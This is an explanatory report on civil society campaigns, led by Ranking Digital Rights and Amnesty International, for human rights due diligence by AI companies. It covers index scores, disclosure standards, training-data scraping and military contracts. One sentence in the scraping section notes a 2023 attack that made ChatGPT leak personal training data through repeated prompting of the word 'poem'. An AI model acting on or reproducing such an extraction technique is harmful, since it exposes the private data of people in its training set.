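# Ranking Digital Rights and the civil society demand for human rights due diligence by AI companies

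## What do the UN Guiding Principles ask of an AI company, and who is pressing for it?

Human rights due diligence is a company's continuing process of identifying harms to people's rights, acting on them, and tracking and reporting the results. Five civil society groups want AI companies to do this and to publish enough for outsiders to judge the work: Ranking Digital Rights (RDR), Access Now, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Business and Human Rights Centre (BHRC). They all draw on the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (UNGPs). John Ruggie, a Harvard professor serving as the UN Secretary-General's special representative, developed the 31 principles over six years of research and consultation. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them on 16 June 2011.

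The UNGPs have three parts. States have a duty to protect people against abuse by companies by passing and enforcing suitable laws. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means they should avoid harming people's rights and address any harm in which they are involved. The third part is access to remedy, which covers both the complaint process and what a harmed person can obtain through it, such as compensation or an end to the harm. Courts and other state bodies form the base of that system, and companies' own complaint channels supplement them.

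The UNGPs create no new obligations in international law, so a company that ignores them breaks the law only where national law covers the same conduct. The UN still does not treat the responsibility to respect human rights as optional. That responsibility applies to companies of every size, wherever they operate, and covers all internationally recognised rights, from privacy to fair conditions at work. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), the UN's guide to the company's part of the UNGPs, rejects any equivalent of a carbon offset for harm to human rights, so an AI company cannot set the benefits of its medical research tools against discrimination by its other products.

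### A chatbot inside a hiring tool

Suppose a company trains a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that many products are built on, and releases a chatbot that runs on it. A software firm builds the chatbot into a tool that screens job applications, and employers buy the tool. A very similar hypothetical appears in *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) from BSR, a nonprofit consultancy whose members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. In BSR's version, the CVs in the training data lead the model to associate accomplishment with men. The model's developer does not correct this, the tool maker does not test for it, and the employer's staff accept the results without checking them. The tool then screens out women disproportionately, although nobody at any of the companies decided that it should.

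The chatbot company starts with a public policy commitment. Under Principle 16, its most senior level approves a statement that draws on relevant expertise and sets out what the company expects of staff and business partners. The company then has to apply the policy throughout its operations, including in staff incentives. A bonus for every recruitment firm the sales team signs up would work against the policy if the team earned nothing for asking what those firms will build.

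Principle 17 extends due diligence to harm that reaches people through a company's business relationships, so the chatbot company must look beyond its own use of the model. It has to assess risks to people, such as the harm discrimination would do to job applicants, whereas a conventional corporate review might consider what a discrimination scandal would cost the company. Due diligence should start as early as possible in a product's development and continue while the product is in use. A company with thousands of business customers may be unable to examine them all, in which case it should identify the areas where the risk is most significant, such as recruitment, and begin there.

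Next, under Principle 18, the company assesses the product's specific effects on specific people, with help from human rights experts and in consultation with the groups it may affect. Here those are job applicants, particularly women, disabled people and members of minorities. The company might test the tool with pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and ask disabled applicants how it handles gaps in their employment. It should assess before launch, before major changes, and at intervals afterwards. A human rights impact assessment, which studies one product, policy or market, can help with this step but does not complete due diligence on its own.

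BSR cautions that a company training a foundation model often does not know what others will build on it, and that a safeguard that suits one product can spoil another. A chatbot for schoolchildren should never produce the sentence "I will kill you", but a tool for novelists may need to. This argument holds for the training stage but is much weaker once the developer is selling access to recruitment firms, because the developer then knows the use, or could ask.

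An employer that uses AI also has its own assessment work to do. The UN Human Rights Council's *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), a report by the council's expert working group on business and human rights, covers organisations that use AI without developing it. The working group wants these companies to start by identifying all the AI systems in their business and business relationships. It found in consultations that many were still at an early stage of identifying how AI affects people's rights.

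### Severity and involvement

Few companies can address every harm at once. Under Principle 24, they should first address the harms that are most severe or that delay would make impossible to undo. Severity has three components: scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediability (the limits on restoring people to their position before the harm). A harm can count as severe on any one of them.

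Standard risk management weighs probability about as heavily as severity. In the United Nations guide, severity matters most, and a low probability does not by itself justify delaying work on a severe harm. This is because a company can spread a rare loss across many products, but the person harmed cannot. Hiring discrimination ranks high in severity because it affects livelihoods, it can reach applicants at every employer that uses the same model, and the job has usually gone to someone else by the time anyone notices.

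Under Principle 19, a company should give responsibility for addressing a harm to people at the right level, with adequate budget and oversight. The action they should take depends on how the company is involved in the harm.

| Involvement | Meaning | Example from the UN guide | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | The company's own activity produces the harm | A restaurant routinely discriminates against customers by race | Stop or prevent the harm; provide remedy |
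| Contributes to | The company's activity helps to bring the harm about, directly or through another party | A company gives user data to a government that uses it to prosecute dissidents | Stop or prevent its contribution; use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm; provide remedy or cooperate in it |
| Directly linked | The company neither caused nor contributed to the harm, but a business relationship connects the harm to its operations, products or services | A clothing supplier passes embroidery to child labourers, in breach of contract | Use its leverage; consider ending the relationship if that fails; remedy is voluntary |

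In the hiring case, the employer that turns women away most plausibly causes the harm, and the tool maker that sold an untested product contributes to it. The chatbot company's role is harder to classify. BSR counts enabling or incentivising others to cause harm as contributing to it, which would cover a developer that knew its model favoured male names and still marketed it to recruiters. A developer that banned the use of its model in hiring, enforced the ban and was deceived by a customer looks only directly linked to the harm. Many real cases probably fall between the two, and the UNGPs contain no precise threshold. The distinction matters because a company that is only directly linked does not owe the rejected applicants a remedy.

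Leverage is a company's ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is doing the harm. The chatbot company has a lot of leverage over a tool maker whose product stops working without the model. It can write bias testing into the contract, screen customers before giving them access, or cut them off. It has far less leverage if it has released the model for anyone to download, because it cannot recall the copies. Small firms have little leverage over their suppliers. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) summarises a July 2026 meeting in Geneva where participants described start-ups that rely on the largest technology companies for models, computing power and data. The UN Human Rights Council working group suggests that businesses buying from the same developers press them jointly.

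Under Principle 20, the company then checks whether its response is working, using both numbers and the views of the people affected. The chatbot company could ask tool makers for the rates at which men and women pass the screening, before and after a fix. Complaint figures are harder to interpret. The United Nations guide warns that a fall in reports of safety breaches may only mean that workers have lost faith in the reporting system or are afraid to use it. In recruitment, complaints may be low simply because applicants don't know that an AI system screened them.

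### What the company has to publish

Principle 21, on communication, matters most for the groups' demands because the groups work largely from what companies disclose. Every company should be prepared to explain how it addresses its effects on human rights, particularly when affected people or their representatives raise concerns. A company whose business poses risks of severe harm should also report formally. In either case, it should provide enough information for others to judge whether its response to the particular harm is adequate, without endangering affected people or staff or breaching "legitimate requirements of commercial confidentiality".

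For its report to be sufficient, the chatbot company would probably have to disclose that it identified hiring discrimination as a risk, how it tested for it and what it found, what it changed in the model, what conditions it places on tool makers, and whether the gap between men and women has since narrowed. A statement that it takes fairness seriously would not be enough, because nobody could use it to evaluate the company's response.

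Demanding that companies publish their impact assessments in full, however, goes further than the Guiding Principles. According to the United Nations guide, Principle 21 does not propose that a company reveal every issue its assessments identify or every step it takes to reduce each risk. A company can meet the standard by giving a good account of the problem and its response while keeping the assessment private.

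The guide defines confidentiality fairly narrowly, so it is not a general excuse for withholding information. It typically covers information crucial to negotiations over a significant transaction, for as long as they last, and information that the law protects against disclosure to third parties. Test results showing that a product disadvantages women do not obviously fall into either category. The UN Human Rights Council working group is stricter on one point. When a business buys an AI system, the group wants algorithmic transparency to take precedence over trade secret claims, especially where the risk to human rights is high. This concerns documentation for the buyer and would not oblige a developer to publish anything.

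Campaigners also have good practical reasons to ask companies to publish their human rights assessments of AI in full, although a company that declines does not breach Principle 21 by doing so. BSR notes that few such assessments had been published in full before its own, and that this has held back learning about how to do them. A reader who has only a company's summary cannot tell what the company left out.

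### Remedy

Under Principle 22, a company that finds it has caused or contributed to harm should provide remedy or cooperate in providing it. For a rejected applicant, this might be a fresh review by a person, an apology, compensation, or a guarantee that the employer will stop using the tool. Under Principle 29, companies should also set up or join a complaint process open directly to the people they may harm. This process should, among other things, be accessible, follow a known procedure with a time frame for each stage, and keep the parties informed (Principle 31).

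In the hiring case, an applicant cannot complain about a system she does not know about, and the UN Human Rights Council working group lists lack of transparency about the use of AI as a key obstacle to remedy. If she does complain, the employer can blame the tool maker, which can blame the chatbot company. BSR proposes that a single point of contact coordinate the response when a remedy requires several companies. This is sensible, but the companies would first have to agree on who takes the role.

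Other bodies have been trying to turn the UNGPs into more detailed guidance for AI. The UN human rights office launched its B-Tech project on technology companies in 2019, according to UN Today, and the project's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (2023) announced three papers on the subject. On 19 February 2026, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the OECD, an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich countries, published due diligence guidance for enterprises that develop or use AI. Campaigners had lobbied over the text for two years and were not satisfied with it. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* calls it useful but faults it for failing to identify AI's many risks to people and the environment. At the July 2026 meeting in Geneva, B-Tech and BSR launched a project on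 cases like the hiring tool, where one firm builds on another's foundation model. They plan to release a practical guide in early 2027.

### The five groups

No UN body can fine a company for neglecting the UNGPs, and binding due diligence laws are separate from them. Much of the pressure on AI companies therefore comes from outside groups, whose methods differ considerably from each other.

RDR scores companies on their published policies, so readers can compare companies and track changes from year to year. Researchers at Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch interview people harmed by a product or practice, gather documents and technical evidence, present their findings to the company, and publish a report with recommendations. These investigations can show what a company did, which a score based on policies cannot, but each usually covers one company or one kind of harm. Access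 Now, a digital rights organisation, campaigns through open letters, policy proposals and direct appeals to companies and lawmakers.

The Business and Human Rights Centre (BHRC), formerly the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, records allegations against companies and asks them to reply. This request has a basis in Principle 21, which says a company should be ready to explain itself when someone raises a concern on behalf of affected people. BHRC's *Technology company dashboards* cover 121 companies and show the allegations alongside lawsuits and benchmark scores, including RDR's. A company with many allegations against it may have done more harm or may simply have attracted more scrutiny.

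RDR is the only one of the five built around a ranking of technology companies. Rebecca MacKinnon, a former CNN journalist, founded it, and it developed within New America, a think tank in Washington. It published its first index in 2015. On 1 January 2024 it moved to the World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that assesses 2,000 large companies against the UN's development goals, and it stayed there for a little over two years. The alliance's *Transition of Ranking Digital Rights from New America* presented the move as a way to connect RDR with a wider set of corporate benchmarks.

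RDR has been independent since April 2026, with Superbloom Design as its fiscal sponsor, an established organisation that gives it a legal and financial home. Ranking Digital Rights' *RDR embraces autonomy and community power* describes the change in the context of funding cuts that have crippled or closed many civil society groups since early 2025, and of pressure on those that remain to accept corporate money. By the time it became independent, RDR had published seven editions of its index, and researchers and activists in more than 40 countries had adapted its method. The International Corporate Accountability Roundtable, a coalition of human rights groups, now co-leads the main research, and RDR plans a new programme on companies that supply generative AI.

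## How does Ranking Digital Rights score companies, and what has it found?

RDR's researchers score companies only on what the companies publish, such as privacy policies, transparency reports, sustainability reports and AI principles. The researchers don't count internal policies or anything that only journalists have reported. Companies therefore get no credit for careful product assessments they keep private and lose no points for breaking their own published policies.

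The index has 58 indicators, each covering one topic. A few apply only to telecoms companies. Ranking Digital Rights' *Explore the data* (2022) groups the indicators into governance, freedom of expression and information, and privacy. Each indicator is divided into elements, which are single questions about what the company discloses. The company gets full credit, partial credit or no credit on each element. RDR averages the element scores to score the indicator, then combines the indicator scores into a total.

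Each of a company's services counts equally towards that total. Google had six in the 2025 edition: Search, Gmail, YouTube, Android, Google Drive and Google Assistant. Ranking Digital Rights' *Google, LLC* (2025) credited the company with explaining better how YouTube recommends videos. It found nothing similar for Gmail, Android, Drive or Assistant, so the improvement could raise Google's total only slightly.

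### Impact assessments of algorithmic systems

The indicator that comes closest to AI due diligence is G4(d), on impact assessments of algorithmic systems. RDR defines these as systems that use algorithms, machine learning or related technologies to automate, optimise or personalise decisions, which covers a news feed as readily as a hiring tool. Ranking Digital Rights' *G4(d). Impact assessment* sets out eight elements:

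1. Does the company assess risks to freedom of expression and information from its development and use of algorithmic systems?
2. Does it assess risks to privacy?
3. Does it assess risks of discrimination?
4. Does it evaluate further when an assessment raises concerns?
5. Do senior executives or board members consider the results in their decisions?
6. Does it conduct assessments on a regular schedule?
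7. Does an external third party assure the assessments?
8. Does that third party hold accreditation to a reputable human rights standard from a credible organisation?

None of the eight covers what the company found or what it changed as a result. RDR does not expect companies to publish detailed results, because they may include sensitive information. So a chatbot company could, in principle, earn full credit on G4(d) without disclosing that its model favours men's CVs. Such a disclosure would fall short of Principle 21 of the UNGPs, because outsiders could not judge from it whether the company had dealt with the problem. Meta complained in 2022 that RDR gave no points for publishing the results of due diligence. In a reply available on BHRC's website, RDR confirmed that these indicators focus on openness about the process.

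Ndiwalana reported in *User data fuels Big Tech's algorithms, and there's no opting out* that RDR found fewer than half the companies conducting human rights impact assessments of their algorithmic systems in 2025. The same was true in 2020 and 2022, so most companies still did not disclose such assessments even after generative AI spread between the last two editions. Alphabet (Google's parent) and Tencent disclosed slightly more about discrimination risks in 2025 than in 2022, but RDR no longer found any disclosure on this from Microsoft.

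Samsung was the only company to ground its AI principles unambiguously in international human rights standards, but Ranking Digital Rights' *Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd* found no evidence that the company conducted human rights due diligence on its algorithms.

RDR also publishes a broader measure of algorithmic transparency, which combines G4(d) with indicators on how companies develop and use algorithms and what control users have. The average in Ranking Digital Rights' *Data Explorer* (2025) was 21%. Meta came fourth with 27%, while Apple scored 10% and Amazon 8%.

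### The 2025 Big Tech edition

RDR published its latest ranking of digital platforms in April 2025. It covered 14 companies and 43 services, and no company scored above 50%.

| Company | Country | 2022 score | 2025 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | US | 50% | 50% |
| Alphabet | US | 47% | 49% |
| Meta | US | 46% | 47% |
| Apple | US | 44% | 44% |
| Kakao | South Korea | 44% | 44% |
| ByteDance | China | – | 43% |
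| X | US | 56% | 40% |
| Yandex | Russia | 35% | 37% |
| Alibaba | China | 26% | 33% |
| Baidu | China | 28% | 33% |
| Tencent | China | 25% | 30% |
| Samsung | South Korea | 26% | 28% |
| Amazon | US | 25% | 27% |
| VK | Russia | 28% | 27% |

The index does not rank OpenAI or Anthropic. It covers voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri, but the six Google services it assessed did not include the Gemini chatbot. It counted only policies in force on 1 August 2024, so the scores now reflect policies from more than two years ago. Google's risk assessment under the EU's Digital Services Act came out in November 2024, too late to count.

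The publicity for the index overstated two results. The World Benchmarking Alliance's press release, *Ranking Digital Rights Index* (2025), said this was the third time in a row that no company had passed 50%. RDR's own data show X, then called Twitter, at 53% in 2020 and 56% in 2022. The claim is true of the targeted advertising indicators, which may be the source of the confusion. The release also said that companies train AI models on users' data without letting them opt out. But Ndiwalana found that for two of the four voice assistants, Amazon and Apple let users control how their data trains the algorithms.

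Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent improved more than any other companies. Alibaba gained 21 points on governance, Tencent nearly 15 and Baidu 11, according to *Why Chinese tech giants are racing to improve transparency* (Zhang, 2025). Alibaba and Tencent made their first human rights commitments, and Baidu disclosed that it works with outside experts on company-wide due diligence. All three still disclosed little about government demands to restrict content or hand over user data, and Ranking Digital Rights scored none of them above 16% on that subject.

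Zhang attributes the gains to pressure from investors and regulators. The Chinese government's crackdown on technology companies, which began in 2020, frightened foreign shareholders. In 2022 the ratings agency Sustainalytics downgraded Tencent over its role in censorship, and investors who screen companies on social and environmental grounds sold more than $1 billion of its shares. Better governance reporting was one way to win such investors back. The timing fits this explanation, and Alibaba and Baidu also gave RDR feedback on its evaluation for the first time, which fits it too. But all three companies started from very low scores, so they had many easy improvements to make.

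Alibaba's gain also shows that the total score reveals little about AI due diligence. The company explained how its main algorithms work in more detail than most of its peers did, but Ranking Digital Rights' *Alibaba Group Holding Limited* found no indication that it had assessed the impact of those algorithms, its targeted advertising or the enforcement of its rules. G4(d) is one of 58 indicators, so if all indicators count equally, it makes up about 2% of the total, and a company can rise several places without assessing any of its AI systems.

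Ranking Digital Rights' *Score changes since 2022* (2025) reports that X's score, by contrast, fell by 14.62 points, the largest decline in the history of the index. The raw scores differ by 16 points, but RDR re-evaluated some of the 2022 scores to make the comparison fair. After Elon Musk bought the company and took it private, X eliminated its human rights team, stopped disclosing who oversees human rights and published no transparency report in 2022 or 2023. It published one in September 2024, a month after RDR's cut-off date.

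X still finished seventh of 14. Its governance score was 9%, but governance accounts for only 11 of the 58 indicators. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights* shows X with 49% on freedom of expression and 44% on privacy. X also ranked first on how companies handle users' data. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and is also a private company, scored similarly, with 54% on freedom of expression and 11% on governance. The governance score is more useful than the overall rank for judging whether a company has a system for finding and fixing harm.

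Impact assessments of targeted advertising were even rarer than those of algorithms. Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2025) identifies Alphabet as the only company to disclose one. RDR based this on a civil rights audit, commissioned by Google, that covered content moderation on the company's advertising platforms, but could not tell whether the audit was part of a regular process. Meta's last civil rights audit was in 2020, and Microsoft had not updated its report on its main human rights issues since 2017. Eleven of the 14 companies disclosed nothing about the advertisements they had removed for breaking their rules. Access Now later wrote to companies about the index's findings.

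### The same question put to 200 companies

In early 2026 the World Benchmarking Alliance, which still housed RDR at the time, published results for a much larger group of 200 technology companies, including chipmakers, telecoms operators and software firms. Its *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* reports that 77 of them had public AI principles, and that 41 of those, just over half, included respect for human rights. Only 24 companies explained how they govern AI internally. None showed that it had conducted a comprehensive human rights impact assessment of the AI systems it developed, bought or used.

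RDR, by contrast, found that some of its 14 companies do assess their algorithms. Much of the difference probably comes from the standard of proof. RDR gives credit to a company that discloses that it conducts assessments and describes the process. The alliance also looked for the scope of the assessment, the groups affected, the AI functions covered and the results, which companies that claimed to do assessments rarely disclosed. Its zero therefore means that no company published enough to meet its criteria. Microsoft came closest, with an assessment it had commissioned of technologies it licenses to law enforcement agencies. Some of the 200 companies may have done thorough assessments and kept them private.

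The alliance also warns that progress is slowing. Only nine companies published AI principles for the first time in 2025, compared with 19 in 2024. A shortage of companies without principles can't explain the drop, since 123 still have none. However, two years of figures are weak evidence of a trend.

Ranking Digital Rights' first index since becoming independent, *2026 RDR Index reveals uneven progress and persistent transparency gaps* (2026), found that all 12 telecoms companies it ranks now disclose some form of human rights impact or risk assessment. That is a low bar, and the disclosures varied widely in quality and depth. Nearly all the companies had also published AI principles or human rights commitments on AI, but few gave concrete information about who oversees their AI systems internally.

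### Standards for generative AI

RDR began work on standards for chatbots and image generators in 2023. It published preliminary standards in June, draft indicators in July and a second draft in October. These documents set out what companies should disclose and how RDR would score it, but they do not evaluate any company.

The standards apply to services that the public can use directly and that generate text or still images. They cover chatbots, for example, but not screening tools sold only to employers. Rogoff, Crabbe-Field and Nabors explain in *Introducing RDR's Preliminary Standards for Generative AI* that they focused on services because RDR's mission concerns users' direct experience, and users generally do not interact with a foundation model itself. Researchers at Stanford University were already evaluating foundation models.

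The draft indicators distinguish flagship services, which run on their own company's foundation model (as ChatGPT did on OpenAI's GPT-3.5), from deployers, which use another company's model (as Microsoft's Bing did with OpenAI's GPT-4). Both usually adapt the model to their own purposes, for example by training it further. Deployers have to answer some extra questions about whether they checked their supplier's work. They should also handle users' complaints even when that means dealing with the supplier, which would reduce the blame-shifting between companies that can keep users from getting a remedy.

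Indicator A1 in Ranking Digital Rights' *Call for Feedback* (2023) covers human rights impact assessments. It has six elements. The sixth covers how deployers made sure that the supplier's own assessments were adequate, and it applies only to them, so a flagship service is scored on the other five. Suppose that partial credit is worth half of full credit, and that a chatbot company with a flagship service has published the following.

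| Element of A1 | What the company has published | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses risks to freedom of expression and information | A review of harmful outputs, with nothing on wrongly refusing lawful requests | 50 |
| Assesses risks to privacy | A privacy review before each launch | 100 |
| Assesses risks of discrimination | Discrimination tests before each launch | 100 |
| Conducts assessments regularly | No schedule | 0 |
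| Explains how the foundation model's provider assesses the model | A short summary that covers only privacy | 50 |

The credits add up to 300, and dividing by five gives a score of 60%. If a deployer made the same disclosures but didn't explain how it checked that its supplier's assessments were adequate, the total would be divided by six, giving a score of 50%.

A job applicant could not tell from the 60% whether the chatbot is biased. A separate indicator, M2, covers disclosure of the model's biases, and for full credit the company's list should be comprehensive at least for the severe ones. A1 is also weaker than the text it came from, Ranking Digital Rights' *Preliminary Standards for Generative AI*, which called on companies to commit to changing or ending projects that an assessment finds likely to harm people. No element of A1 covers that commitment, although it would be one of the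 better signs that an assessment can affect a decision.

RDR made a more deliberate compromise on consent. Indicator M5 has three elements. In the first two, RDR asks which personal information the company used when it modified the foundation model and how it obtained affirmative consent from the people concerned, who must have taken some action such as ticking a box. The third covers the foundation model's original training, which typically uses huge amounts of text and images from the public internet. The company can earn full credit on this element if the model's provider clearly explains why it could not seek consent.

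RDR had previously called on companies not to train algorithms on personal information without opt-in consent, a stricter position than EU data protection law. It lowered the standard for foundation models because it wants its standards to be achievable and judged that most providers could not meet this one in the near future. As a result, the third element no longer distinguishes a provider that obtained consent from one that gave a good reason for not doing so. A company that obtained no affirmative consent at any stage could still score 67% on M5 by listing the personal information it used and pointing to its provider's explanation.

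RDR planned to use the indicators in a Generative AI Accountability Scorecard. In June 2023 it promised the scorecard for late that year, and the October draft still gave the date as autumn 2023. RDR does not appear to have published it. In early December 2026, RDR's news page did not list the scorecard, and its page on the preliminary standards still described measurable indicators as a future plan. RDR did not use the drafts in the 2025 index either, because it kept the 2022 indicators for that edition.

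In April 2026, Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) announced a new programme that will examine the transparency, power and partnerships of companies that supply generative AI. RDR plans to build on its earlier standards for algorithms and is open to dialogue with the companies, provided they do not use it for "transparency washing". In the announcement, RDR did not name any companies or give a date for the first results.

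## What have the other groups demanded, and how have AI companies replied?

RDR's indicators on impact assessments cover the process. The other groups often want the results too, and sometimes want a company to withdraw a product or drop a customer.

The broadest demands on generative AI come from Amnesty International's *Violations in the Shell*, a briefing on how companies collect and use training data. Amnesty published it on 27 May 2026 and also promoted it as *Unlawful by Design*. Its researchers assessed popular products, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DeepSeek, against international human rights law. The briefing is a legal argument based on academic papers, reports by other civil society groups, press investigations and the companies' own documents. The researchers describe no tests of their own and no interviews with people whose data the companies took.

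### The argument about scraping

AI companies get much of their training data by web scraping, which means using automated software to copy content from websites. Amnesty International cites reports that up to 60% of the training data for systems like ChatGPT came from Common Crawl, a repository of scraped pages. Common Crawl covered at least 60 million web domains when OpenAI built GPT-3. Amnesty had no such figures for GPT-5 but infers that newer models very probably use similar collections. Models can also output personal data from their training sets. In 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to do this by telling it to repeat the word "poem" over and over.

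The legal argument has five steps:

1. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, protects people against "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with their privacy.
2. People keep some of that protection for information they have shared in public.
3. Bulk scraping takes personal data without people's knowledge or consent, so it interferes with their privacy.
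4. An interference is permissible only if clear law provides for it, it has a legitimate aim, and it is necessary and proportionate to that aim.
5. Indiscriminate mass collection is never proportionate, so systems that depend on it conflict with Article 17.

The first three steps are convincing. Someone who posted a holiday photograph in 2009 did not agree to its use in an image generator, and the opt-outs that Meta and Google now offer do not cover data already scraped from the web.

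The fourth step is harder to apply to a company, because the three-part test was designed for states. It suits a police surveillance programme, which must be authorised by law and might aim to protect national security or public order. A company training a chatbot usually has no statute authorising it to collect data, and its aim is commercial. If the test were applied literally, search engines would seem to fail it too, since they crawl many of the same pages.

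Amnesty International has a partial answer. The UN committee that monitors the treaty expects states to regulate the personal data that private bodies hold, and the UNGPs make companies responsible for respecting privacy whatever the state does, so it is reasonable to ask an AI company to show that its data collection is necessary and proportionate. But the UNGPs are not binding, so failing to show this does not by itself make the company's product unlawful. Amnesty also focuses on proportionality and says little about whether training a general-purpose model is a legitimate aim.

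That omission also affects the proportionality step. A proportionate measure is the least intrusive one that achieves the aim. Amnesty suggests small language models as a less intrusive alternative, since developers often train them on narrower, specialised data. They are a real alternative for a company that wants a tool for one industry, but much less so for one that wants a general-purpose chatbot.

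A further difficulty is that consent is only one of several legal bases for using personal data under EU data protection law. European data protection authorities accept others in some cases, including legitimate interest, which requires a company to weigh its purpose against the effects on the people concerned. Amnesty itself lists legitimate interest among the factors that may decide whether a tool violates privacy. It also notes that Italy's data protection authority accused OpenAI in January 2024 of breaking EU law by scraping, and that OpenAI claimed a public interest exception to the consent requirement. But a dispute over one company's legal basis does not establish that all scraping without consent is illegal.

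Amnesty calls these systems "fundamentally incompatible" with human rights law in its summary, but says in its conclusions that many of their design features "appear incompatible with aspects of" that law. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better. The companies gathered an enormous amount of personal data and have not published enough for outsiders to check whether they removed it before training. That is a serious failure of due diligence, even if a court would find the scraping lawful.

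### What Amnesty wants companies and governments to do

Amnesty International wants companies to stop scraping personal data without consent and to carry out due diligence throughout the development and use of their systems. It also wants them to publish regular human rights impact assessments, with details on particular countries, groups such as children, and changes to products, and to set up complaint procedures that are easy to find and understand and that produce a timely response. Neither RDR's G4(d) nor Principle 21 requires companies to publish the assessments themselves.

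Amnesty says governments should legally require companies to carry out due diligence and to assess a generative AI system's effects on human rights before releasing it. It says the assessments should cover the whole supply chain, including the minerals in the chips.

Amnesty also wants governments to ban standalone generative AI systems built on unlawful scraping. "Standalone" means the company sells the product for its ability to generate content, as with a chatbot. A word processor with an optional AI feature falls outside the definition, so a company could apparently keep a banned chatbot's model on the market by putting it inside other software.

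Amnesty gives two definitions of unlawful scraping, and the scope of the ban depends on which one applies. The briefing defines it as bulk collection of training data from the web without safeguards against taking personal data without consent. The press release, Amnesty International's *Global* (2026), leaves out the condition about safeguards. A developer that reliably filtered out personal data would avoid the ban under the first definition but not under the second, which would cover even a model trained only on scraped encyclopaedia articles.

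In the briefing's conclusion, Amnesty extends the ban to systems that have "demonstrated patterns of discrimination". Since Amnesty regards bias as a consistent feature of generative AI, the ban could cover most of the leading chatbots. It makes a milder recommendation to companies, that they should remove discriminatory biases and withdraw a model only if they cannot do so.

### Ten letters, five replies

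Amnesty International wrote to ten companies, not all with the same questions, and five had replied by the time it published. The response was weaker on scraping. Amnesty sent those findings to six developers (Google, OpenAI, Meta, Stability AI, Midjourney and DeepSeek), and only OpenAI and Meta replied. The other three replies came from companies it had asked about discrimination or the environment.

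| Company | Subject of Amnesty's letter | Standards cited in the reply | Main claims in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Scraping and related concerns | Its own supplier code, Model Spec and usage policies | It excludes sources that aggregate large amounts of personal data |
| Meta | Scraping and related concerns | UNGPs and the OECD's AI principles | Links to its human rights reports for 2023–2025 and other documents |
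| Amazon | Environment | UNGPs | It assessed its cloud business and supply chains in 2025 |
| Intel | Discrimination | UNGPs, OECD guidelines and international labour conventions | It assesses impacts periodically but may not control every end use |
| Microsoft | Environment | None in Amnesty's summary | It commissioned an impact assessment of its generative AI |

According to Amnesty International's summary, OpenAI's reply relies on its supplier code, which applies to businesses that sell to OpenAI, its usage policies, which apply to customers, and its Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. A person could not learn from these documents whether OpenAI had assessed the effect of its own data collection on their privacy. Amnesty objects more generally that usage policies shift responsibility from the developer to the user.

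Meta and Amazon cited the standard Amnesty was applying but provided little further evidence. Meta said it lacked time for a detailed answer, although it replied almost three weeks after the letter. Amazon described due diligence across all its operations, including those that support AI, but to Amnesty's knowledge it has not published the action plans from its 2025 assessment. Neither reply has enough detail to meet Principle 21.

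OpenAI was more specific than Meta about scraping. It said it had limited the personal data used in training, partly by leaving out sources that contain a lot of it. Amnesty did not verify this and wrote that it did not directly affect the findings. Amnesty dismissed the measure too quickly, because the briefing defines scraping as unlawful only where the developer fails to protect against collecting personal data. The measure would probably still not be enough, since personal data also appears on ordinary web pages, but Amnesty should have asked how well the filtering works.

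### Military customers

On 5 May 2026 Amnesty wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the military use of generative AI. Anthropic had not replied when Amnesty published the correspondence, according to the accompanying note, Amnesty International's *Global* (2026). The lack of a reply is weak evidence about Anthropic's policy. Anthropic had already refused to lift contractual limits on the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in March the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

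OpenAI (2026) answered on 12 May with a two-page letter. It described three red lines in its work with the US Department of War: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons systems and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract also prohibits illegal activity. OpenAI promised technical guardrails and embedded staff to watch for misuse, and said it would work with the department to remedy any breach.

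These commitments are more concrete than those most companies gave Amnesty. But OpenAI did not mention the UNGPs, an impact assessment, consultation with people whom military use might harm, or any way for them to complain. The red line on surveillance explicitly refers to domestic surveillance, but the people most at risk from a military's use of AI often live abroad. OpenAI also did not say whether it would end the contract if the department crossed a red line.

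In June 2026 Amnesty and Access Now went further. Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, signed by 137 organisations and many employees of Google and OpenAI, calls on companies to stop selling AI systems that help militaries select people as targets. It also asks them to keep large language models out of military decision-making until there is meaningful human control and accountability. The signatories argue that having a person approve each decision is not enough at present, because someone reviewing targets at great speed may just accept the system's recommendations. OpenAI's red lines seem to allow a model to propose targets for a person to approve.

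The groups' demands on Microsoft concern one customer, the Israeli military. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Sources in the unit said the military had used the data to identify bombing targets in Gaza. Microsoft reviewed the allegations, found evidence for parts of the report and announced on 25 September that it had disabled some cloud and AI services.

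Human Rights Watch, Amnesty, Access Now and three other organisations wrote to Microsoft the next day. They welcomed the decision but asked the company to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities, suspend any service that contributes to abuses and end the relationship if it finds such a contribution. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) bases these demands on the UNGPs, which Microsoft publicly endorses. In a conflict, a company should do heightened due diligence because the risk of gross abuses is greater, and Microsoft had not disclosed whether it had. An earlier review that Microsoft commissioned had found no evidence by May 2025 that the military had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza.

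Microsoft told the groups it would respond at the end of October. On 7 May 2026 Access Now, Amnesty and three other organisations wrote again, asking it to publish the findings of its investigation, according to the EFF, an American digital rights group that signed the letter. In *Microsoft come clean about your ties to the Israeli military*, Access Now complains that the company has not disclosed which services it suspended and which remain active. Microsoft has acted on the abuse that journalists exposed, but outsiders cannot tell the extent of its response.

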